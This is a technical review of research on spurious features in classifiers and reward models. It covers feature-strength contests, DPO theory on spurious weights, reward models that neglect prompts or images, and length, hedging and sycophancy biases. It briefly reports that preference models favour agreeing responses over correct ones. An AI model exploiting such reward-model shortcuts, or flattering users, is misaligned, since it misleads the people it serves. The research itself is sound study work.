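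The experiment covered 663 pairs of features, with each pair correlated in both directions, which made 1,326 contests between features. For example, one classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose, and another learned to separate English code from Spanish prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Some of the classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Others were probes, which are linear classifiers that read the activations of the unchanged model, usually averaged over the passage.

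The result of a contest, D(A, B), is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A rather than B on the test passages. The researchers gave each feature one number, its strength s, chosen so that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

A gap of 5 in log-odds means odds of about 150 to 1 that the network follows feature A. Elo ratings in chess similarly predict a result from the gap between two players' ratings, and the formula has the same form as the one for a reward model's margin.

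To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. The predictions explained 74% of the variance for fine-tuning (an R² of 0.74) and 85% for probes. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

A single number per feature usually predicts which feature the model will rely on, but not always. The model relied on mood when it learned to separate happy, confident passages from sad, hedged ones, but on confidence when it learned to separate sad, confident passages from happy, hedged ones. Results were also unstable when the two features were nearly equal in strength, and in about 40% of these fine-tuning runs the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every passage.

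The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. Exaggerating a weak feature helped only a little. One test passage, false in every sentence, claimed in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, and the fine-tuned classifier still sorted it by tone. Across all features that could be exaggerated, exaggeration shifted the fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 on the log-odds scale, enough to reverse many close contests but few clear ones. It shifted the probes by only 0.2. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning made more use of all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness.

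If the honest answers in a preference dataset are also the more formal ones, a reward model may learn to reward formality. The researchers also tested reward models and DPO, using an earlier set of 21 features. When they trained a reward model on comparisons in which quality and style varied together, the style feature that had dominated in classification also dominated in the reward model. They report no figures for this, so it is unclear how reliable the pattern is. Models trained with DPO generally relied on the same feature as the classifier. The agreement score for DPO was 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost the same as the 0.81 for supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers compared the two only on pairs with a clear winner.

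Naming the intended feature in an instruction can change which feature a network relies on. One instruction was to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Such instructions moved the fine-tuned classifiers towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, and in the larger model they worked even for lying. They barely affected the probes. Developers could give a reward model a similar instruction, but the study tested these instructions only on classifiers.

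The researchers added one of the two missing groups of examples that separate the features to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. In 69% of pairs, the classifier then also labelled the other group correctly. The method failed once the gap in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7, and most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours.

An AI system ran most of these experiments to a human's design, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. The main worry is the generated passages, which the author only spot-checked. The strengths were measured on features that were perfectly correlated in training, so they don't show whether a network would rely more on a strong but less predictive feature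 or a weak but more predictive one.

### How much evidence it takes to overcome a shortcut

An earlier experiment varied the evidence against the shortcut. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, the policy earned reward for a positive continuation if the prompt contained "film", and for a negative one if it contained "movie". Most prompts began with "A film review:" or "Movie review:", so the policy could also rely on whether the prompt began with "A". Prompts that began with "A movie review:" were the evidence against this shortcut.

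Cruz and colleagues measured how extractable each feature was before reinforcement learning. They trained a probe to detect each feature and calculated how many bits it took to transmit the probe and the labels. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. The last column of the table shows what share of the training examples had to be counterexamples before the policy began to earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

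| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Bits for intended feature | Bits for spurious feature | Share of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" rather than "movie" | opening "A" | 174 | 113 | 1% |
| high rating out of 10 | the word "review" | 207 | 117 | 5% |
| even number of spaces | opening hyphen | 907 | 171 | 50% |

The harder the intended feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the policy needed. The 50% in the last row overstates the policy's success, because it seems to have learned to write negative reviews whatever the prompt. In most tasks, the policy still did badly on prompts that contained only the intended feature, so it had not fully learned the rule. Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which the policy failed on prompts with neither feature, which may have made the pattern look cleaner.

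This experiment tested policies, not reward models. Both features were in the prompt rather than the response, and the reward always depended on the intended one, so the result shows that a policy can adopt a shortcut even when the reward is correct. An earlier study by Lovering and colleagues found the same bias towards features that are easier to extract in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how a reward model learns.

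### What pretraining changes

The language model inside a reward model has usually been trained on a large amount of text before preference training begins. Its activations therefore already represent, to some degree, most of the features that could predict a preference, such as length, tone and whether a claim is true. Preference training adjusts these representations, but much of its effect is on how strongly each one influences the score.

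A simplified case shows which feature has the advantage. Suppose accuracy shifts the activations by +u in an accurate response and −u in an inaccurate one, and length shifts them by +v or −v. In every training pair the winner is both accurate and long, so its activations contain u + v and the loser's contain −u − v. A scalar head that starts at zero then learns weights proportional to u + v. For a short accurate response against a long inaccurate one, the margin is proportional to

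(u + v) · (2u − 2v) = 2(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²).

The score follows whichever feature shifts the activations further. If length shifts them twice as far as accuracy, a long, inaccurate response scores higher than a short, accurate one. The researchers who ran the contests derived this for probes, and the derivation explains why subtracting one feature's strength from the other's predicts the result so well.

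The head in this example is linear, and Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks. In their data, however, the two features sometimes disagreed, so the examples contained information about how much weight to give each. Here the features never disagree in training, so nothing corrects one feature's initial advantage.

Fine-tuning the whole model makes the outcome harder to predict. The features' strengths under fine-tuning had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with average activations over a passage, but 0.85 with activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Reward models also compute their score from the last token, so developers might be able to estimate in advance which features will dominate.

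Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a model should need fewer examples before it switches away from a simple shortcut. They did not test this. Pretraining also makes shortcuts such as tone and formatting easier to use, so the effect depends on which feature it helps more. In the experiments that paired lying with other text features, every model was pretrained, and the models still relied on most of those features more than on lying. The order of learning may contribute, since Lampinen and colleagues found that networks tend to represent features more strongly if they learn them earlier. A language model probably learns to recognise an emotional tone long before it can tell whether a claim about tides is true.

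## Why can spurious reliance survive any amount of preference data?

Moya and colleagues argue that DPO would put weight on spurious features even if the model had unlimited comparisons, could compute every feature equally easily, and learned from annotators who choose on the core features alone. Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which training changes only the weights of fixed features. The same mathematics applies to reward models that are linear in their features. The conclusion holds for some kinds of preference data, but it fails when the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model in the core features.

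### The minimiser of an approximate loss

Let Δφ again be the winner's features minus the loser's and θ the change in the weights, so that the margin is z = β θ · Δφ. The theory needs only two averages over the training distribution:

μ = E[Δφ] and Σ = E[Δφ Δφᵀ].

The vector μ measures how much more of each feature the winner has on average. The matrix Σ contains the average products of the differences. Its diagonal entries, such as Σ_cc for a core feature and Σ_ss for a spurious one, are average squared differences, and Σ_cs is the average product of the core and spurious differences. Moya and colleagues call Σ_cs a correlation, but they do not subtract the means, so it can be nonzero even for statistically independent features.

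The full loss generally has no minimiser that one can write as a formula. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that the weights change so little that the margins stay well below 1, which they call the local regime. The loss is then close to a quadratic:

−log σ(z) ≈ ln 2 − z/2 + z²/8.

Its average over the training distribution is

ln 2 − (β/2) θ · μ + (β²/8) θᵀΣθ.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ = 0, and the solution is

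θ* = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ.

This formula does not depend on the number of comparisons. More comparisons improve the estimates of μ and Σ, which brings the trained weights closer to θ*, including its spurious part.

Apart from a constant, the quadratic equals (z − 2)²/8. The approximate loss for every pair is therefore lowest at a margin of 2, and it penalises a margin of 3 as much as a margin of 1. The true loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

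### Two channels

With one core feature and one spurious feature, the formula gives the spurious weight

θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The first product in the numerator comes from mean spurious bias, meaning that winners have more (or less) of the spurious feature than losers on average. This bias affects training from the first step, when the weights are zero and the gradient is −(β/2)μ. If winners are longer on average, that step gives length a positive weight.

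The second product comes from leakage, which occurs when Σ_cs is not zero. This can happen even if winners and losers have the same average amount of the spurious feature. Suppose that in half of the pairs the winner is much better (a core difference of 3) and one unit longer, and in the other half it is slightly better (a core difference of 1) and one unit shorter. The average length difference is zero, but Σ_cs is 1, and the formula gives a core weight of 1/β and a length weight of −1/β.

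Moya and colleagues describe leakage as core weight that passes into the spurious features. The formula has a minus sign, so the model penalises length here rather than rewarding it. The penalty lowers the margin on the easy pairs and raises it on the hard ones, so all of them reach the target of 2.

Both channels are properties of the distribution that the comparisons come from, a point Moya and colleagues repeat in a later paper on selecting ties. In their lay summary, they conclude that more data will not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes.

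### A model that misranks pairs with correct labels

In the following example, the better response wins every comparison. The core difference is 1 or 3 with equal chance. The spurious difference is +1 in 90% of pairs and −1 in the rest, independently of the core difference. The averages are

μ_c = 2, μ_s = 0.8, Σ_cc = 5, Σ_ss = 1, Σ_cs = 1.6.

The weights Σ⁻¹μ are then 0.295 for the core feature and 0.328 for the spurious one, before multiplying by 2/β. If a response has a core advantage of 1 and a spurious disadvantage of 1, its margin is proportional to

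0.295 − 0.328 = −0.033.

The model ranks this pair wrongly, although it was trained on many such pairs, all correctly labelled. Such pairs make up 5% of the training distribution, and the model ranks the other 95% correctly.

The spurious weight causes more errors when the correlation weakens or reverses. If the spurious feature becomes independent of quality, favouring the better response half the time, the same model gets 25% of pairs wrong. If the feature favours the worse response in 90% of pairs, the model gets 45% wrong.

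Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance on new data into two terms. The estimation term comes from having a finite number of comparisons, and its main part shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and those for the new one. Adding more comparisons from the training distribution does not change it. If the spurious statistics do not change, the spurious weight causes no shift loss to first order.

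### When the channels cancel

The spurious weight is zero whenever Σ_cc μ_s = Σ_cs μ_c. This happens if the expected spurious difference is proportional to the core difference, so that E[Δφ_s | Δφ_c] = k Δφ_c for some constant k, because then μ_s = k μ_c and Σ_cs = k Σ_cc.

The example breaks this condition because the expected spurious difference is 0.8 whether the core difference is 1 or 3. Suppose the spurious feature favours the winner in 65% of the close pairs and 95% of the clear ones. Its expected difference is then 0.3 in the close pairs and 0.9 in the clear ones, which is proportional to the core difference. Its weight is therefore exactly zero, even though the feature still favours the winner in 80% of all pairs.

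Such exceptions are consistent with the theorem, under which the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either channel is present. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so choosing μ and Σ at random would almost never produce an exception. But preference data do not come from random choices of μ and Σ, and one common assumption about annotators does produce one.

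Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and prefer A to B with probability σ(w · D), where D is the difference in core features between A and B. DPO is then a correctly specified logistic regression. Its exact population optimum (the best weights given infinitely many comparisons) is θ_c = w/β for the core features and θ_s = 0 for the spurious ones. If Σ is invertible, this optimum is unique. The result holds however strongly the spurious features correlate with the core ones, and it agrees with the guarantee by Pukdee and colleagues.

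The approximation gives the same answer where it is accurate. When w is small, μ is approximately ½Σ(w, 0), so the formula gives θ* ≈ (w/β, 0). Mean spurious bias and leakage are both present but cancel. The theorem therefore does not show that spurious reliance is unavoidable for annotators who behave as the DPO loss assumes. Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't require Bradley–Terry annotators, which makes it more general but not very informative about this special case.

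Moya and colleagues' tests with linear models fit this reading. In the run that matched the formula most closely, they drew the winner-minus-loser differences directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean. This is equivalent to using a Bradley–Terry annotator with weights 2C⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the differences and C is their covariance. The labels therefore depend on the spurious features unless the spurious part of that vector is zero. In another run that confirmed a spurious weight, they gave the annotator a direct preference for the spurious features. These runs check the algebra, but they do not show that a model learns a shortcut from labels that depend only on quality.

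A third run did use an annotator who considered only the core features. The margins grew past 1, outside the local regime. The spurious weights overshot the values the formulas predicted, then drifted down, but were still above them after 15,000 steps.

### What the approximation leaves out

The worked example also violates the small-change assumption. At θ*, the margins on its four kinds of pair are 1.25, 2.43, −0.07 and 1.11. The approximation of σ(z) behind the formula has an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1 but almost 0.12 at a margin of 2, and beyond 2 it gives a pair's gradient the wrong sign. A smaller β would not help, because θ* grows in proportion to 1/β, which leaves the margins unchanged. The formula is accurate at its own minimum only if the features barely predict the winner.

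The full logistic loss gives a different result. Let a be β times the core weight and b be β times the spurious weight. Because the better response always wins, the loss keeps falling as a grows, and there is no finite optimum. Once a is large, the pairs with a core difference of 1 determine b. The push towards a higher b comes from the 45% of pairs with differences (1, +1), and the push towards a lower b comes from the 5% with (1, −1). They balance when

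0.45 · e^(−(a + b)) = 0.05 · e^(−(a − b)),

so b approaches ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, while a grows without limit. The spurious share of the weights tends to zero. If training starts from zero and uses small gradient steps, b also stays below half of a throughout, so the model never misranks the pair that the approximate solution gets wrong.

Even with unlimited data, however, training time is limited. With a fixed step size, b is still about 44% of a when a reaches 2. It takes roughly 10,000 times as long for b to fall to a tenth of a, and a real run would stop long before then.

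A small share can also have a large effect on the policy. If two responses are equally good but one has one unit more of the spurious feature, their rewards differ only because of the spurious weight b. When b reaches 1.10, training has multiplied the odds of writing the response with more of the feature by 3^(1/β), which is 9 for β = 0.5 and about 59,000 for β = 0.1.

In other datasets, the spurious share does not vanish. When a linear model can rank every training pair correctly, long training with the logistic loss moves the weights towards the direction that maximises the smallest margin relative to the size of the weight vector. In the leakage example, where the winner is longer only when it is much better, that direction gives quality and length equal weights with opposite signs. All the labels are right and length adds no information once quality is known, yet the model penalises length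 as strongly as it rewards quality, so it would reject a response that is half a unit better but one unit longer.

Annotator errors can have a similar effect. Suppose annotators in the first example pick the better response in 90% of pairs, whether the core difference is 1 or 3, and their errors are unrelated to the spurious feature. Their choices still depend only on the core feature. But a Bradley–Terry score linear in the core difference must predict fewer errors when the difference is 3 than when it is 1. The spurious feature favours the better response equally often in both cases, so it helps the model fit the constant error rate.

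The table compares the solutions. All weights are multiplied by β, and the last column is for the pair with a core advantage of 1 and a spurious disadvantage of 1.

| Labels and loss | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, approximate loss | 0.59 | 0.66 | No |
| Always right, full loss | Grows without limit | Tends to 1.10 | Yes |
| Right in 90% of pairs, full loss | 0.78 | 0.62 | Yes |
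| Right in 55% of pairs, full loss | 0.059 | 0.066 | No |
| Bradley–Terry in the core feature, full loss | True weight | 0 | Yes |

When annotators are right only 55% of the time, the margins are small, so minimizing the full loss gives nearly the same ratio of weights as the formula. The model then ranks the pair wrongly even with infinite data and complete training. The theorem therefore describes a real problem, but whether it arises depends on how the annotators' error rate changes with the difference in quality. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but there is little reason to expect their error rates to follow its curve exactly.

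### Stopping before the optimum

Training may pass through weights that rely on the spurious feature even when the exact optimum ignores it. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.75, and the labels follow a weak Bradley–Terry preference for the core feature alone. The first gradient step gives the spurious feature 75% as much weight as the core one, because that step depends only on the average difference in each feature between winners and losers.

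With small gradient steps, the spurious weight peaks at 31% of the true core weight, when the core weight has reached 59% of its final value. It then takes about 12 times as long to drop to 1% as it took to reach its peak. This could explain the overshoot and slow decline in Moya and colleagues' run with a core-only annotator.

Training on more comparisons for the same number of steps would leave this spurious weight in place, but more data does help if each new comparison adds a training step. A fixed penalty on large weights also leaves some spurious weight at any sample size, because spreading weight across correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one.

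### Tests with more and more data

In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs, then tested them on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the sign of the spurious features reversed. With more training data, accuracy on the ordinary pairs grew slightly, while accuracy on the reversed pairs levelled off just below the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper describes the labels in this experiment as Bradley–Terry choices based on the core features. If the spurious features added no information about those labels, the exact optimum would give them zero weight and reversing them would have no effect. So either the spurious features carried extra information about the labels, or something kept training from reaching the optimum, possibly the experiment's limit on the total size of the weights.

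Another experiment used a neural network that could not see the features separately. Each response had a hidden quality q, and an annotator chose between responses according to q. A fixed random network then mixed three kinds of input:

- ten core features, each equal to q plus noise with a standard deviation of 1
- ten spurious features that correlated with q at 0.9
- one shortcut that followed q with a noise of only 0.15

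Moya and colleagues trained a small network on the mixed inputs with between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, doubling the number each time. When they reversed the spurious correlations at test time, accuracy stayed near 25% at every size, so the network was ranking most of these pairs by the wrong features. Adding ties to the training data did raise accuracy.

The flat 25% is good evidence that more data from the same source may not remove a shortcut, but it does not test the theorem, because the network never received q itself. If the noise in the ten core features is independent, averaging them still leaves an error of about 0.32, more than twice the noise in the single shortcut. The shortcut was therefore spurious but not redundant, since it gave the network information about q that the core features lacked. Even a perfect classifier for the training distribution would have relied on it.

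Spurious reliance may often persist in real reward models because they can measure an answer's length or confidence more exactly than its truth. If annotators know more about quality than the model can infer from the text, length and confidence can help predict their choices even when the annotators ignore both. More comparisons of the same kind would then teach the model to use these features more precisely.

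## Do reward models ignore the prompt or the image when the response alone predicts the label?

A reward model needs the prompt to judge quality, because a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to another, but it can often predict the label from the response alone. In the Everest example, the winner gives a reason and the loser hedges, and most people would probably pick the same winner without seeing the question. If the user had asked about sea level instead, the hedged "100 °C" would be right, but a model that had learned to score responses alone would still score the other answer higher.

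Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels from the margin between two responses, so the prompt helps only in combination with the response. Suppose half the prompts ask for a long answer and half for a short one, and the response that complies always wins. Length alone then doesn't predict which response wins, and the model has to learn an exclusive-or of the requested length and the response's length, like the hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

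Training rarely forces a model to learn such combinations. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that there are so many possible responses that two comparisons seldom contain the same pair of responses. A score that depends only on the response can therefore widen the margin between the preferred and rejected responses in every training pair. A falling training loss doesn't show whether the prompt is redundant or carries information about the labels that the model has failed to use.

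### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an openly available reward model, on two of its training datasets. They replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and recomputed the margin between the two responses' rewards. The new margins still centred on the original values, so the margin depended mostly on the responses. This doesn't show that the model ranked any pair wrongly, because a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, and it is then unclear which should score higher.

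To measure the effect for a single pair, they split the margin m(x) of response A over response B under prompt x into two parts:

m(x) = m_related(x) + m_free.

The prompt-free part, m_free, is Mao and colleagues' answer to the question of which response the model prefers when the prompt is unknown. The prompt-related part is what the prompt adds. They choose m_free so that

average over prompts of σ(m(x) − m_free) = ½.

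The prompt-free preference, m_free, is chosen so that removing it leaves the model favouring neither response on average. This condition follows from the information-theoretic requirement that the prompt-related preference carry no information about the prompt-free one. The average preference that remains falls steadily as m_free rises, so a binary search finds the right value without training another model.

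With a plain average of the rewards, a few prompts with extreme rewards would determine which response ranks higher. In an example from the paper, response A scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on those few prompts and 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, although B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

The average should cover the prompts that could have led to these two responses. Developers who have the language model that wrote the responses can weight each prompt by the probability that the model would write them in reply to it. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the actual prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. The result then depends on p. If the margin is 3 under the actual prompt and 1 under all the others, m_free is 1.2 for p = 0.1, 2 for p = 0.5 and 3 for p = 1. The split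 is therefore better for comparing pairs than for measuring how far a model ignores the prompt.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may not divide into a sum like this, and they don't use the prompt-related part as a score. They also leave out DPO because its implicit reward can be very unstable when a response doesn't belong to the prompt.

### Postponing the pairs that the responses already settle

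The method uses the split to select comparisons for training. At each step, it computes the prompt-free margin of the winner over the loser and trains only on pairs where this margin is small or negative. A negative margin means the model would score the loser higher without the prompt, so training on the pair either weakens that preference or strengthens the prompt-related part. Pairs with a large prompt-free margin return to the dataset a limited number of times and may qualify later. The threshold moves during training because the scale of the margins changes.

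Mao and colleagues first tried this with a one-billion-parameter model on two artificial versions of SHP, a public preference dataset. In one, the longer response won 80% of the comparisons. Ordinary training quickly raised the prompt-free margin on the pairs where the longer response won and lowered it on the others. Training on the selected pairs kept the margin near zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

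In the other version, the prompt carried information missing from the responses. Mao and colleagues took half of the comparisons and added a copy of each with the opposite label. The copy's prompt ended with a request for the shortest possible response if the original winner was longer, and for the longest otherwise. A score that depends only on the response must get either the original or the copy wrong. After ordinary training, the prompt-free part still dominated the margins, and it favoured the responses that had originally lost. This model's RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the added copies and 51.6% for their method.

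The model appears to neglect information it needs, but the evidence is ambiguous. The estimate counts some of the margin under the actual prompt as prompt-free, so a model that had correctly learned to follow the added requests could also show a large prompt-free margin on the copies. RewardBench doesn't measure whether the model followed the requests, and guessing would score about 50% on it. Measuring accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, with and without the request, would test this more directly.

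The gains were larger with bigger models and ordinary data. Mao and colleagues trained on 300,000 comparisons from a public collection and compared their method with RRM, an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench accuracy, Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
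| AlpacaEval 2 win rate after DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, best of 32 | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

The last two rows give length-adjusted win rates from using reward models trained on SHP to select responses, either for DPO training or directly. These are averages of three runs, and the difference from RRM after DPO is about as large as the variation between runs. The benchmarks also don't show why the scores improved, because postponing pairs with a large prompt-free margin reduces reliance on length and style whether or not the model uses the prompt more.

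### How much of a conversation does a reward model use?

In a dialogue, the prompt is the whole conversation up to the response. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then tested the model on held-out comparisons while deleting the conversation from the beginning onwards.

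| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Dou and colleagues take the small drop in accuracy at 90% as a sign that the model has learned a shortcut. But the last tenth of a conversation usually contains the user's latest message, and when Dou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which parts mattered for judging the responses, it most often picked parts near the end. The earlier turns may have been redundant for most of these comparisons. Accuracy fell by almost 7 points between 90% and 97%, so the model did use the end of the conversation.

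They also measured attention at the final token, where the model computes its score. Attention is the set of weights with which each layer of a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Markers for the beginning and end of the text received most of it. The five parts of the conversation together received between 5% and 22%, depending on the layer, and the response received between 6% and 20%. These ranges are similar, although Dou and colleagues stress how little attention the conversation received. Attention at the final token is also an incomplete measure of how much the model uses the conversation, because the response's tokens have already drawn on it in earlier layers.

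They also compare the pairs that the model judged correctly with those it got wrong, and conclude that it paid more attention to the context when it was right. However, the attention weights they report add up to one within the context in both groups, so they can show only where in the context the attention went, not how much the context received.

Changing what the user wants gives stronger evidence that reward models neglect the prompt. In one case, a user asked for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and the reward model gave a response about meal planning and nutrients a score of 3.06. Dou and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that the user asked how to reduce their environmental impact, and the same response still scored 2.91. They then tested the model on RPR, a dataset in which the better of two responses to a question changes with the scenario. The model failed to change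 its preference in 81% of cases.

So the model had not learned to judge these responses by what the user wanted. It may have had little opportunity to learn this, if its training data, HH-RLHF, contains few comparisons in which the user's situation decides between two otherwise acceptable responses.

The proposed remedy, AttnRM, trains the reward model's attention directly. A language model marks the parts of the conversation that matter for judging the responses. The training objective then rewards attention to those parts, and a penalty keeps the reward model from concentrating its attention on a few tokens. In the diet example, the score of the unsuitable response fell from 2.89 to 1.57 when the question changed. Average accuracy on four sets of comparisons from other sources rose only from 58.8% to 60.7%.

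The method did more for policies trained against the reward model. GPT-4o preferred their summaries in 62% of comparisons with policies trained using an ordinary reward model, and preferred the other policies' summaries in 29%. A gain on summaries makes sense because nobody can judge a summary without the original text. But the marked passages also give the reward model information from a second language model, so the gain doesn't prove that the ordinary labels contained enough information to teach it the same thing.

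### Reward models that hardly need the image

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal reward models, which score an answer to a question about an image. They also trained a second model without the image, and the experiments on prompts lack a comparable control. They used three datasets, each built differently. GPT-4V labelled the comparisons in VLFeedback, the bad answers in POVID are good ones with false details inserted, and people corrected a model's errors for RLHF-V.

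The following accuracies are for models based on InternVL2-8B, each tested on new examples from its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Training and testing without images lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. In POVID the image was almost entirely redundant, because text alone predicted 99.5% of the labels. The other two datasets are less clear. Text alone failed to predict about 15% of their labels, and adding the image reduced that by less than 2 points. The remaining errors could come from noise in the labels, or from visual information that the model failed to extract.

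Li and colleagues then tested each model on the two datasets it had not seen. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%, and the model with a perfect score on POVID got 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. The amount of data was not the main reason for the drop, since a model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions reached 78.8% on the other datasets and one trained on all 79,000 reached 79.3%. The text-only models stayed accurate on test pairs with no overall length advantage for the winner, so length was not their main shortcut. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could identify the bad answer without using the image.

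To link the failures to reliance on text, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model ranked a pair correctly. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. This probably overstates the effect of the shortcut, because two models with the same starting weights and training data will also tend to fail on the same difficult or mislabelled pairs.

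Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

w = L_text / (L_main + L_text),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that pair. Suppose the main model is undecided. If the text-only model gives the winner a probability of 95%, the weight is 0.07, and if it gives the winner 30%, the weight is 0.63. A pair that neither model can predict gets 0.5, so the method doesn't simply concentrate on labelling errors. Developers discard the text-only model after training.

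With this weighting, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, on familiar ones. If the ordinary models had left much useful visual information unused, relying more on the image should have improved accuracy on familiar data too. The result better fits redundancy, in which text and image both predicted the labels and the weighting shifted reliance towards the one that also worked on unfamiliar datasets.

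Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a visual benchmark, and used reward models trained on RLHF-V to select one. The ordinary reward model's selections scored 39.9, worse than the 43.4 for answers generated without selection, while the reweighted model's selections scored 44.5.

### Separating redundancy from neglect

The same control would work for prompts. Researchers could train two reward models on the same comparisons, one with the prompts and one without, and test both on new comparisons from the same source. Deleting the prompt only at test time would not show how well the response alone can predict the label, because the model was not trained to predict from the response alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the images only for testing lowered the score by 2.8 points, more than twice the drop from leaving them out of both training and testing.

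If the two models were equally accurate, the prompts could be redundant, or the model could be failing to use them. To tell which, people could judge the new pairs first without the prompt and then with it. If the prompt raised their agreement with the original labels by ten points but the model's accuracy by only one, the labels would depend on the prompt in a way the model had not learned. If the prompt barely helped people either, the dataset would more likely be the problem.

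## Which shortcuts do trained reward models have, and what do they do to the policies trained on them?

Even reward models near the top of public leaderboards change their scores depending on how long an answer is, how certain it sounds, whether it agrees with the user and where it appears in a list of options. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in five openly available reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four are recent, with three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from AllenAI. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

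Two of these biases were reported in 2023. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, Singhal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that preference models often choose a response that agrees with the user over a correct one.

### Length counts in both directions

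Fein and colleagues tested how length affects reward models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) from a small language model. They then had the same model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

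| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for longer solutions. The four newer models penalise the long solution, in AllenAI's case by 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected, but they did not test versions trained on uncurated data, so the cause is uncertain. Rewriting the solutions may also have changed more than their length, for example by adding mistakes or repetition.

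On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the same four models still tended to give longer responses higher scores. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so part of the correlation may come from differences between the prompts. A reward model can therefore favour length overall and still penalise it on maths problems, which a single measure of length bias would not show.

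### Confidence, agreement and position

Hedging also had a large effect. Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The reward models' accuracy was on average 22.6 percentage points lower when only the correct answer was hedged than when neither answer was. The drop was 9 points for DeBERTa and between 23 and 31 points for the newer models.

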